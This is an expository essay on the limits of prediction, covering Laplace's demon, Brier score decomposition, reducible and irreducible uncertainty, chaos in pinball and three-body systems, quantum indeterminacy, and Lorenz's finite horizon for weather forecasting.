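# Whether perfect prediction would eliminate uncertainty and disagreement

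## What it would mean to predict perfectly

In the philosophy of science, a perfect predictor is a forecaster that knows so much and reasons so well that nobody could improve on its statements about the future. Philosophers have used the idea to ask whether the present determines the future, and statisticians have used it to ask how good a forecast can get. Because much human argument is about what will happen, such a forecaster might seem to end many disagreements as well as the uncertainty behind them, which raises the question of how much of each would remain.

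The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known version of the idea in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can analyse all of this. For that intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". His model was astronomy, where Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607 and predicted its return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut had then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance.

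Later writers call this intelligence Laplace's demon. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) list what it needs: the exact laws by which the world changes, the exact state of the world now, and unlimited computation. To show what happens when one of these is missing, they imagine two apprentices to the demon who forecast the number of fish in a pond each week. The senior apprentice has the true law and unlimited computation, but her observations are slightly imprecise. She cannot predict the exact population, but she can assign probabilities to all the starting states that fit her observations, run each state forward, and report the resulting probabilities. Her forecasts remain as informative as her observations allow.

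The freshman also lacks the true law. On a scale where a full pond counts as 1, his law's predictions for a single week differ from the true law's by at most 0.005. In the simulation, his probabilities roughly matched the senior apprentice's after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and he was giving high probabilities to populations that did not occur. A nearly true law can therefore yield badly wrong probabilities. But the simulation used one starting point and one equation, from a family known for magnifying small errors, so other slightly wrong laws may not fail as badly.

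### Three claims in one phrase

"Perfect prediction" runs together at least three different claims, and an argument for one of them is easily taken as an argument for another.

The strongest form of perfect prediction is perfect certainty, which means giving probability 1 to everything that will happen and 0 to everything that will not. The intelligence Laplace imagined would have this certainty.

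A weaker claim is that a predictor gives the best possible probabilities, meaning the most accurate ones that anyone could draw from all the information a predictor could have. The senior apprentice does this with what she has. If the world contains genuine chance, as quantum physics may imply, then the demon can do no more than this either; Frigg and colleagues remark that in such a universe he would make perfect probability forecasts. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, draw the contrast with a comet and a die. Better theory and better observation bring the return time of a comet ever closer to certainty. If social events resemble the roll of a die, even a flawless forecaster has only a probability to offer, and the individual outcomes will go on surprising everyone. (Laplace would have objected to the die. On his view, someone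 who knew the throw exactly would know the face.)

The weakest claim is that a system forecasts better than all humans. Such a system could beat people on every question and still often be wrong, if the questions are hard enough. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a machine with as much computing power and memory as one likes, bound only by the laws of physics, and argues that it would still not know everything. The paper notes that such a machine might have little room to outdo people, either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone good at it. Outperforming human forecasters therefore doesn't show how close a system is to the limit of what can be predicted.

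### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, so testing a forecaster requires many forecasts. One test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

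Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a more demanding measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For an event that either happens or does not, the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Forecasts that are always certain and right score 0, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and forecasts that are always certain and wrong score 1. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every score; the figures here use the halved scale that is now usual for events with two outcomes.

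Brier wanted a score that no forecaster could improve by announcing something other than what she believed. A little algebra shows that he found one. Suppose an event has chance p and the forecaster announces q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The squared gap (q − p)² is zero only when the forecaster announces the chance itself, so she scores best on average by being honest. The other part, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on what she announces. It is 0.09 for an event with a chance of 0.9 and 0.25 for a fair coin, and it is zero only when the chance is 0 or 1. Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored about 0.095 on the halved scale, where a forecast of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21.

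In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to take such a score apart, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. The formulas are easiest to follow in the restatement by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability announced. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability announced in a group and the share of events in that group that happened, with each group weighted by its size. It is zero for perfect calibration, so that, confusingly, a low reliability term is a good one. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus the overall share, and then:

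Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Kolassa stresses in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the forecast does not enter the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often the events happen.

In a set of 1,000 events, 500 have a true chance of 0.9 and 500 have a true chance of 0.5. On average, 450 of the first group and 250 of the second will happen, 700 in all, so the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster. A forecaster who always predicts the average, 0.7, has perfect calibration but no resolution, and scores 0.21. A forecaster who knows every true chance also has perfect calibration, but she separates the events into two groups whose chances are each 0.2 from the average. Her resolution is therefore 0.2² = 0.04, and her score is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. The other formula also gives 0.17, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

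| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The true chance of each event | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Perfect certainty | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

These are expected scores, and the scores from any actual run of events would vary slightly around them. The last two rows show the gap between the best possible probabilities and perfect certainty. A forecaster who tries to close that gap by sounding more certain gets the score in the top row, which is worse than the score for saying 50% to everything.

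It matters which of Murphy's terms a forecaster needs to improve because, as Zhu and Ebert observe, statistical correction can always fix reliability afterwards but cannot improve resolution. If a forecaster always says 0.5 and seven events in ten happen, we can read her 0.5 as 0.7, and her score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Correction can't lower it further, so to reach 0.17 somebody has to find out which events belong to which half. Martin and colleagues describe a real case, an earlier study of how widely posts spread on Twitter. Its predictions matched the actual spread almost exactly on average but accounted for only about a third of the variation between individual posts.

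### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Reducible uncertainty is uncertainty that more data, better models or more computation would remove. The technical literature calls it epistemic. Irreducible uncertainty, which the same literature calls aleatoric after the Latin word for a die, is what remains whatever the predictor does, relative to a stated set of obtainable information. For the person who always says 0.7, then, 0.04 of the score is reducible and 0.17 irreducible, provided that nobody can find out more about an event than its true chance. (Murphy's "uncertainty" is something else again. It stands at 0.21 in every row of the table, including the row for perfect certainty.)

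That proviso matters because a chance can depend on what we know. Laplace imagines three urns, one containing only black balls and the other two only white. If we know nothing more, the chance that a ball drawn from urn C is black is one third. It rises to one half if we learn that urn A holds white balls, and to certainty if we learn that B does too, although the contents of the urns never change. In the kind of world Laplace believed in, every chance between 0 and 1 depends on information in this way, so the "true chance" of 0.9 in the earlier example can only mean the best probability for anyone with a given, incomplete set of information.

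More information cannot make the best forecast worse. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that a larger set of information always gives a better expected score, unless the smaller set already led to the same forecast. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) states that additional variables help only to the extent that they carry information about the outcome. This matters for a system that knows more than all humans together, because it might know an enormous amount that has no bearing on the question.

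Uncertainty labeled "irreducible" can also become reducible when someone measures something new. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of the subject, gives an example in which two classes of objects overlap on a single measurement, so nobody can tell which class an object in the overlap belongs to. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely. The survey concludes that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting of the problem.

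Young (2026) proves this observation formally in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a simple example. A hidden coin toss determines the answer to a question about one place, but all the data come from another place, where every result is a fresh, independent toss. A million observations from the second place leave the answer at even odds, while a single observation from the first settles it. Whether more data would remove the uncertainty therefore depends on which data are collected. The example is artificial, but Young also proves a milder version in which a small share of the data comes from the first place. The uncertainty then shrinks, but a smaller share means that more data are needed.

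Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that when researchers report that a life outcome is hard to predict, they have shown only that it is hard to predict from the information they had. They attribute a forecast's error to a poor model, poor measurement of the outcome, poor or missing measurement of the factors relevant to it, and real randomness. Even the amount of error due to randomness depends on the question. It is easier to predict how a person will vote in the next election than in the third from now, and easier to predict whether she will have a child than when. Yan and Rahal conclude that it is impossible to know whether a forecaster has removed all the reducible error.

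The worked example shows why a score cannot reveal this. The 500 events that the forecaster with a score of 0.17 puts at 0.5 could be a mixture of 250 with a chance of 0.9 and 250 with a chance of 0.1, depending on a factor she has never measured. Half of the 500 would still happen, so her calibration would still be perfect and her score would still be 0.17. A rival who had measured that factor would score 0.09, but she could not have told from her own record that a better score was possible.

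As an argument about scores this seems to me beyond dispute.

Evidence about where the ceiling lies could still come from outside the record, for instance from a physical theory on which there is nothing further to measure, and Yan and Rahal allow that some outcomes may be genuinely random. On their argument, the fact that the best forecasters have stopped improving does not establish that there is nothing more to know. Their argument also gives no reason to conclude that there is more to know, because a ceiling that nobody can locate may still exist and may be low.

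### Two kinds of disagreement

A woman and her neighbour disagree about an old oak on the boundary between their gardens. She thinks it will fall on her garage within ten years, and he thinks it will outlive them both. This is a factual disagreement, a difference over what is or will be the case, and a good forecast can help resolve it. Suppose they both come to accept that the tree has a 3% chance of falling on the garage in that time. She may still want it felled because she cares more about the garage, and he may still want to keep it because he cares more about the shade. This is a preference disagreement, a difference over which outcome is better, and it can remain even when they agree on all the facts.

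People disagree about facts for more than one reason. Laplace thought that one of the principal causes was that people hold different data. In his example, an audience hears an extraordinary story. Listeners who know nothing else believe the speaker, while one who knows that equally trustworthy men reject the story doubts it. Laplace added that two people can also weigh the same data differently and so reach different results, especially on complicated questions. A forecaster that shared all its information would remove the differences in data, but people might still weigh the data differently, unless they simply took the forecaster's word.

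How much uncertainty would remain under perfect prediction is therefore a separate question from how much disagreement would end. The neighbours could agree on a probability that leaves the oak's fate uncertain. They could also be certain that it will stand for another century and still disagree about whether to fell it.

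## Physics: chaos and quantum chance

Suppose a forecaster has everything Laplace's demon has except exact knowledge of the starting state. How much this limits her predictions depends on the system. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts based on even a very good measurement eventually become unreliable, and she can calculate roughly when.

### How long a measurement lasts

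Suppose that she measures the starting state with an error d0. While the error is still small, its size after a time t is roughly

d(t) = d0 · exp(λt)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. (The actual rate fluctuates from moment to moment, so λ is an average.) Now let D be the error at which her forecast does no better than the long-run average. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

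T = (1/λ) · ln(D/d0)

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of her measurements. Each tenfold improvement adds the same ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times.

*On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) gives a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681, in the model's own units of time, for one arrangement of three bodies moving under gravity. At that rate, measuring positions to within a millionth of the system's size gives a prediction horizon of about 82 units. The paper also considers a measurement accurate to the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. In some theories of quantum gravity, positions closer together than this cannot be distinguished. For a system as wide as the Milky Way, that error is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of the system's size, which gives a horizon of about 764 units. Making the measurement more than 10⁴⁹ times as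 precise therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, arranged in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance db apart, meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points. If the directions the edge faces at those points differ by an angle dθ, then db = R cos θ dθ, where θ is the ball's angle from a head-on hit. The rebounding paths diverge by an angle of 2dθ, so after crossing the gap they are at least 2L dθ = (2L/R) · db/cos θ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least 2L/R = 5.

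Each bounce multiplies the error by 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. A millionfold better measurement would extend the forecast by ln(10⁶)/ln 5 ≈ 8.6 bounces.

The same arithmetic applies to slower systems. *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (Berry, 2001) discusses Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically with a Lyapunov time of about 100 days. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) cites a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the solar system.

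| System | Lyapunov time | Gain from a tenfold better measurement | Gain from a millionfold better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball among the disks | 0.6 bounces | 1.4 bounces | 8.6 bounces |
| Tumbling of Hyperion | 100 days | 230 days | 3.8 years |
| Orbits of the planets | 5 million years | 12 million years | 69 million years |

The bottom row shows how the solar system can be chaotic and still be the standard example of a predictable system. Over a thousand years, chaos enlarges an error in the planets' positions by about 0.02%. Astronomers can therefore list eclipses for centuries ahead. For the most distant ones, the main doubt is where on the ground the shadow will fall, because the Earth's rotation is slightly uneven.

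Popular accounts sometimes mistake the Lyapunov time for the prediction horizon. Discover's *Does Chaos Rule the Cosmos*, reporting work by Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom at MIT, said that calculations of the planets' motion would be "completely wrong after a mere 4 million years". But with a Lyapunov time of that order, an error only roughly doubles or triples in 4 million years. An error of one kilometre in a planet's position would take about 90 million years to grow to the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

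### One electron and three black holes

In 1978 Michael Berry made a calculation that illustrates how much a forecaster of a chaotic system would have to know. He treated the molecules of the air in a room as Newtonian billiard balls and calculated how many collisions it would take for their paths to change completely if the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe were removed. The answer is about 60, according to lecture slides from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which refer to an exercise in a textbook by the astrophysicist T. Padmanabhan.

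A molecule of air travels nearly two hundred times its own width between collisions, so each collision magnifies an error by roughly that factor. Sixty collisions, which take about nine billionths of a second, magnify it by more than 10¹³⁰. In a Newtonian world, a forecaster would therefore have to account for all the matter in the universe to follow the molecules for even that long.

Boekholt and colleagues tested whether a computer could reverse the motion of three black holes. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so a sufficiently precise calculation should be able to return the bodies to where they started. They simulated 1,212 starting arrangements of three equal masses, each released from rest. They ran each simulation until one body escaped for good, then reversed every velocity and checked whether the bodies returned to their starting positions. At roughly the precision of ordinary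 computer arithmetic, about half the trios failed the test. Greater precision lowered the share of failures, but halving it required more than ten billion times the precision.

They then applied this trend to three black holes, each of a million solar masses, about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. At that precision, the fitted line gives the share of failures as 10 to the power 0.15 − 0.029 × 51, or just under 5%. They conclude that up to 5% of such trios are fundamentally unpredictable.

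That figure is for trios with no overall rotation. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, found that rotating trios are more chaotic, although the researchers had expected the reverse. Rotating trios stay together for longer, which gives errors more time to grow, and the errors also grow faster. The unpredictable share rose to about 30% for supermassive black holes with a typical amount of rotation, and to about 50% for trios on smaller scales.

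All these shares depend on applying Newton's laws down to the Planck length and treating that length as a lower limit, although nobody has a tested theory of physics at that scale. The limit may hardly matter in practice, since Boekholt and Portegies Zwart calculate that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs a trio more than a Planck-length shift does. Berry's electron is an extreme example of such an outside disturbance.

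But by the same figures, at least half of the trios remain predictable. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) magnified one part of the map of starting positions until neighbouring points lay 1/320 of a Planck length apart, and still found regular regions among the chaotic ones. If a trio starts inside a regular region, a shift that small does not change the outcome.

Even the chaotic trios are predictable as a group. Boekholt and colleagues mapped how long each trio lasted, once with a crude calculation and once with a very precise one. The same starting point could give very different lifetimes on the two maps, but a statistical test detected no difference between the two sets of lifetimes. So a forecaster who can't be certain about one trio can still give good probabilities. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the long-run statistics also change unpredictably,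 and then a forecaster may not be able to give good probabilities either.

### The quantum floor

Newton's physics allows d0 to shrink to zero, but quantum theory does not. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the spread in a particle's position multiplied by the spread in its momentum cannot be smaller than ħ/2, about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds. Better instruments would not remove this limit, because it applies to the states a particle can be in.

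Under the uncertainty principle, the more precisely a bouncing ball's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes, and this adds uncertainty to its position by the next bounce. For a ball of mass m with time t between bounces, the initial uncertainty in position equals the uncertainty added by the velocity when each is √(ħt/2m).

Heninger puts the floor at the width of an atom without giving a calculation. For a steel pinball, the quantum floor is much lower. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at one metre per second, the formula gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, more than ten million times smaller than an atom. If the uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce, it then takes about 22 bounces to reach the size of the disks. Twelve bounces may still be the practical limit, because heat jostles the ball and its surface is made of atoms. Either way, a game of pinball soon becomes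 unpredictable, since lowering the floor ten-million-fold adds only about ten bounces.

The minimum uncertainty is larger for light objects. For a nitrogen molecule in air, the same formula gives a spread of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres by the next collision, which is roughly the molecule's own width. Quantum uncertainty therefore spoils the forecast after one or two collisions, well before the sixty needed for the distant electron to do so.

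Berry calls the common claim that chaos amplifies quantum indeterminacy "misleading", because a perfectly isolated quantum system cannot be chaotic. Its energies are discrete, which rules out the endlessly fine detail that chaotic motion develops. He estimates that this difference would take about 37 years to show in the moon Hyperion. The figure is 100 days × ln(10⁵⁸), where 10⁵⁸ is roughly the moon's rotational angular momentum in units of Planck's constant. After that, an isolated Hyperion would settle into a calmer motion.

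No astronomer expects to see this calming, because Hyperion is not isolated and sunlight falls on it. A single photon has far too little energy to affect the tumbling, but it is enough to scramble the relations between parts of Hyperion's quantum wave that the calming depends on. This scrambling, which physicists call decoherence, brings back ordinary chaos.

Berry's correction matters for the physics, but it doesn't help the forecaster. He accepts that chaos magnifies uncertainty from any source, and no large object in the real world is isolated. If anything, she would have to know more, including the light falling on an object.

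### What Bell tests exclude

The quantum limit on prediction might still reflect only ignorance. Perhaps every particle has an exact position and velocity that we don't have access to. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test one version of this idea.

Send two particles to stations far apart. At each station an experimenter chooses one of two measurements, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry their answers with them from the start: A and A′ for the two possible measurements at the first station, B and B′ for those at the second. Suppose also that the choice at one station does not affect the answer at the other. Then consider the combination

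AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

Because B and B′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to 2√2, about 2.83.

Experiments have supported quantum theory since the 1970s, and in 2015 several groups closed the main loopholes in earlier experiments. At Delft, a team led by Ronald Hanson put the stations 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to pass between them during a measurement, and obtained 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20.

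The tests show that three assumptions cannot all be true: that the answers exist beforehand, that nothing travels faster than light to adjust them, and that the experimenters' choices have no connection with the answers. The third assumption matters because the experimenters learn only one of the four products from each pair, so they must rely on a fair sample. The tests do not show which assumption fails, and they do not establish that the world is indeterministic.

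Superdeterministic theories drop the assumption that detector settings are chosen independently of the particles being measured. Following the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer, Chen (2022) describes these theories in *Strong Determinism* as deterministic and local, with the particles' hidden properties statistically tied to the detector settings. A superdeterministic theory could in principle give better forecasts than quantum theory, but nobody has yet produced one that does.

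### Collapse, Bohm and Everett

Better-developed accounts of quantum theory disagree about whether chance is fundamental, yet they agree closely about what a forecaster can do.

In collapse theories, chance is basic. In the best-known version, Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber proposed in 1986 that the quantum wave of any single particle spontaneously contracts to a small region, perhaps once every hundred million years or so. A visible object contains so many particles that the wave of one of them contracts almost at once, which fixes the object's position. The law gives only the probability of a contraction at each place, so if the theory is right, even Laplace's demon would have only the best possible probabilities.

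Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. Every particle has an exact position at all times, and the quantum wave guides its motion. Bell's argument does not rule out the theory, because the guidance acts instantly across any distance. But anyone inside a Bohmian world faces what the theory's supporters call absolute uncertainty. As Chen explains, an observer who knows a system's wave cannot know more about where the particles are than the probabilities the wave gives. Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information a predictor can obtain, so a forecaster inside this deterministic world faces irreducible uncertainty even though a demon outside it could predict everything.

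The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wave never collapses and that every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. The theory is again deterministic. As Marletto (2016) summarises Everett's explanation in *Constructor Theory of Probability*, the result still surprises us because the observer divides into several versions, each of which sees a different outcome, so there is no fact in advance about which outcome she will see. Marletto stresses that perfect knowledge of the laws and the starting state would remove the uncertainty in a chaotic system but not in a quantum measurement.

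Chen takes this further by constructing a version of Everett's theory in which the laws permit only one possible history of the whole branching universe. A demon in that world could deduce the entire history from the laws without observing anything. But people still couldn't use the theory to predict with certainty who will win the next election. The deduced history includes every branch, and someone living in one of them wouldn't know which one she was in, so her predictions would still be probabilities. For the sake of argument, Chen assumes that Everett's followers can explain why those probabilities take the values seen in experiments, which critics dispute.

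Whether the world is deterministic matters less to a forecaster than one might expect, because in all three theories someone who is part of the world can give only a probability for when a given radioactive atom will decay.

### Whether a coin toss is a quantum event

Most people care about everyday events rather than single atoms, so it matters how much everyday chance comes from quantum physics. In *Origin of Probabilities and Their Application to the Multiverse* (2014), the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips claim that every successful practical use of probability, including the 50% chance of heads in a coin toss, comes from quantum fluctuations that ordinary processes have magnified.

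In their account of the coin toss, quantum uncertainty enters through the nervous system. The molecules that carry signals between nerve cells drift through water, jostled by collisions that are quantum-uncertain in the same way as those in air. This makes the timing of nerve signals vary by about a millisecond, so the hand throws or catches the coin slightly early or late, which can change the number of half turns the coin makes.

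The last step in the argument is the weakest. A coin that spins 40 times a second makes only one twenty-fifth of a turn in a millisecond, so a timing variation of that size can randomise the toss only if the coin spins much faster or the hand magnifies the variation. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine built that tosses a coin so regularly that it lands the same way up every time, which suggests that the randomness comes from the person. This fits the first part of Albrecht and Phillips's account, but it doesn't show that the person's unsteadiness has a quantum origin.

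The general claim is harder to accept. Someone who has not calculated the billionth digit of pi can reasonably give each possible value a probability of one in ten, even though no fluctuation determined the digit. Albrecht and Phillips could reply that some physical process led her to ask about that digit and not another, but this would explain only her choice of question, and the digit would still be fixed.

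An outcome with a quantum origin can be settled long before anyone learns the result. Even if the uncertainty in a coin toss comes from quantum events, for example, it is irreducible only until the coin leaves the thumb. After that, the coin's flight follows ordinary mechanics, and a forecaster with a good camera could predict heads or tails before it lands.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos that a superintelligence could not be omniscient. Acting well often requires knowing what will happen, but a chaotic system is predictable only up to a certain time horizon. Greater intelligence cannot extend that horizon far, because quantum uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can know the system's initial state, and because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of that precision.

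Heninger and Johnson's most ambitious example is the human brain. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, the research group they wrote for, puts the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity in neurons at under a second. It concludes that even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original brain's activity within about a second, wherever that activity is chaotic. The paper states this limit too confidently, because the horizon formula implies that an extremely precise copy should keep matching for many Lyapunov times. A mismatch between neurons also need not produce a different decision. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain are not behaving chaotically or because their statistics are steady. Heninger and Johnson leave open how important chaos is for the brain as a whole.

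Readers who commented on Heninger and Johnson objected that intelligent agents seldom need this kind of prediction. People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A good planner, on this view, chooses plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. Heninger himself describes skilled pinball players doing this. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so that it spends little time among the disks. He presents this as evidence of a limit on skill, but a commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually means avoiding difficult situations.

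Correcting course also requires much less precision than predicting. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and wanted to keep it within a millimetre of a chosen path. Errors grow fivefold per bounce, so she would have to place it to within a fifth of a millimetre each time, and she could continue indefinitely. To do the same for a hundred bounces with a single launch, she would need a precision of about 10⁻⁷³ metres, far below the Planck length. Sometimes control requires no measurement at all. For example, shaking a pendulum's pivot up and down fast enough will hold the pendulum upright.

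Sensitivity can even help an agent, because a well-chosen, very small push to a chaotic system eventually has a large effect. The possibility of controlling chaotic systems this way is a successful objection to the idea that chaos makes a superintelligence weak. AI Impacts partly concedes this, accepting that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the chaotic regions.

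Even under this reply, the uncontrolled system remains unpredictable, which is why the agent has to keep intervening. Several commenters who supported the reply made this point themselves. If the agent loses contact with the system, it loses control of the details within a few Lyapunov times. It must still predict a short way ahead to know which way to push, and other agents may push back. Control also makes the future predictable only by replacing the future that would have happened with one the agent has chosen. The fact that a skilled player could catch a ball does not help anyone predict where it would be after thirty bounces if left untouched.

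## Weather: how far ahead a forecast can reach

In an ordinary chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by the same amount of time. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, argued that for weather each improvement adds less time than the one before, and that the total never passes a fixed number of days.

### How forecasters make a forecast

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations supply millions of measurements a day, but leave gaps. To fill these, forecasters take their previous forecast, which gives a rough value for every place, and correct it towards the new measurements. They repeat this every few hours, which carries information forward from older measurements for a short time. The meteorologist George Craig estimates in lecture slides that a forecast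 effectively uses four to five days' worth of data.

A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, applies the equations for motion, heat and moisture to each cell, and calculates the changes in short time steps. It can only approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud. Because the estimate of the starting state is never exact, forecasters run the model from many starting states that fit the observations. They call the set of runs an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses 50 runs. If 35 of them bring rain to a town on Friday, the chance of rain is about 70%.

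Meteorologists often measure a forecast's skill by its anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal for the time of year with the actual ones. A perfect forecast has a correlation of 1, and by convention a forecast is useful while its correlation stays above 0.6. Since about 1980, forecasts have gained roughly a day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics now reach about ten days.

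### Lorenz's argument of 1969

The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to pressure systems thousands of kilometres across, and the small ones disturb the larger ones. If a forecast misplaces a thundercloud, the error spreads to the surrounding storm and later to the weather of a continent. Errors grow faster at smaller scales because small eddies form and disappear quickly. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids of this kind obey deterministic laws but are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

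A set of lecture slides, ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), gives a short version of the argument. Let k be the wavenumber, which is large for small features, and let E(k) be the kinetic energy of the wind per unit of wavenumber. These two quantities combine to give a time in only one way:

t(k) = k^(−3/2) · E(k)^(−1/2)

The argument assumes that errors need about this long to spread from features of one size to features twice as large. In the turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3). Then t(k) is proportional to k^(−2/3), which means that the time grows as length to the power 2/3. Halving the length multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last and longest step takes a time T, errors that start at ever smaller scales need

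T · (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = T / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T

to reach the top. The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum.

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict weather systems 2,000 km across, and errors in features half that size take five days (a round number for illustration) to ruin the forecast. The table shows how much further ahead she can forecast as she eliminates errors at finer scales. In the last column, each halving of the scale adds another five days, much as each halving of the error adds a fixed amount of time in ordinary chaos.

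| Largest features with errors at the start | Range on Lorenz's argument | Range if every halving adds five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 days | 5 days |
| 500 km | 8.1 days | 10 days |
| 250 km | 10.1 days | 15 days |
| 2 km | 13.4 days | 50 days |
| 2 m | 13.5 days | 100 days |

Observing every weather feature down to a few metres, instead of a few kilometres, would be extremely expensive but would extend a forecast by only about three hours.

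The result depends on how quickly energy falls off towards small scales. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the series has a finite sum only when p is less than 3. Aircraft measurements show p close to 5/3 only for features smaller than about 400 km. For larger features, p is close to 3, so every halving takes about the same time. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised the case p = 5/3, even at the scale of whole weather systems.

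The limit is still finite despite this objection, because the shrinking series still applies below 400 km and only a few halvings separate 400 km from the largest weather systems. But most of the forecast time then comes from the large scales, and the simple series cannot be used to calculate how much they contribute. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory implies predictability must eventually decay but does not give the rate.

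The smallest eddies may also matter less in practice than the butterfly effect implies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were at the longest wavelengths. In their model, a very small relative error in a large weather system degrades a forecast as much as a large relative error in small eddies. They suggest that errors in the large systems often limit storm forecasts.

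### Where the two weeks come from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

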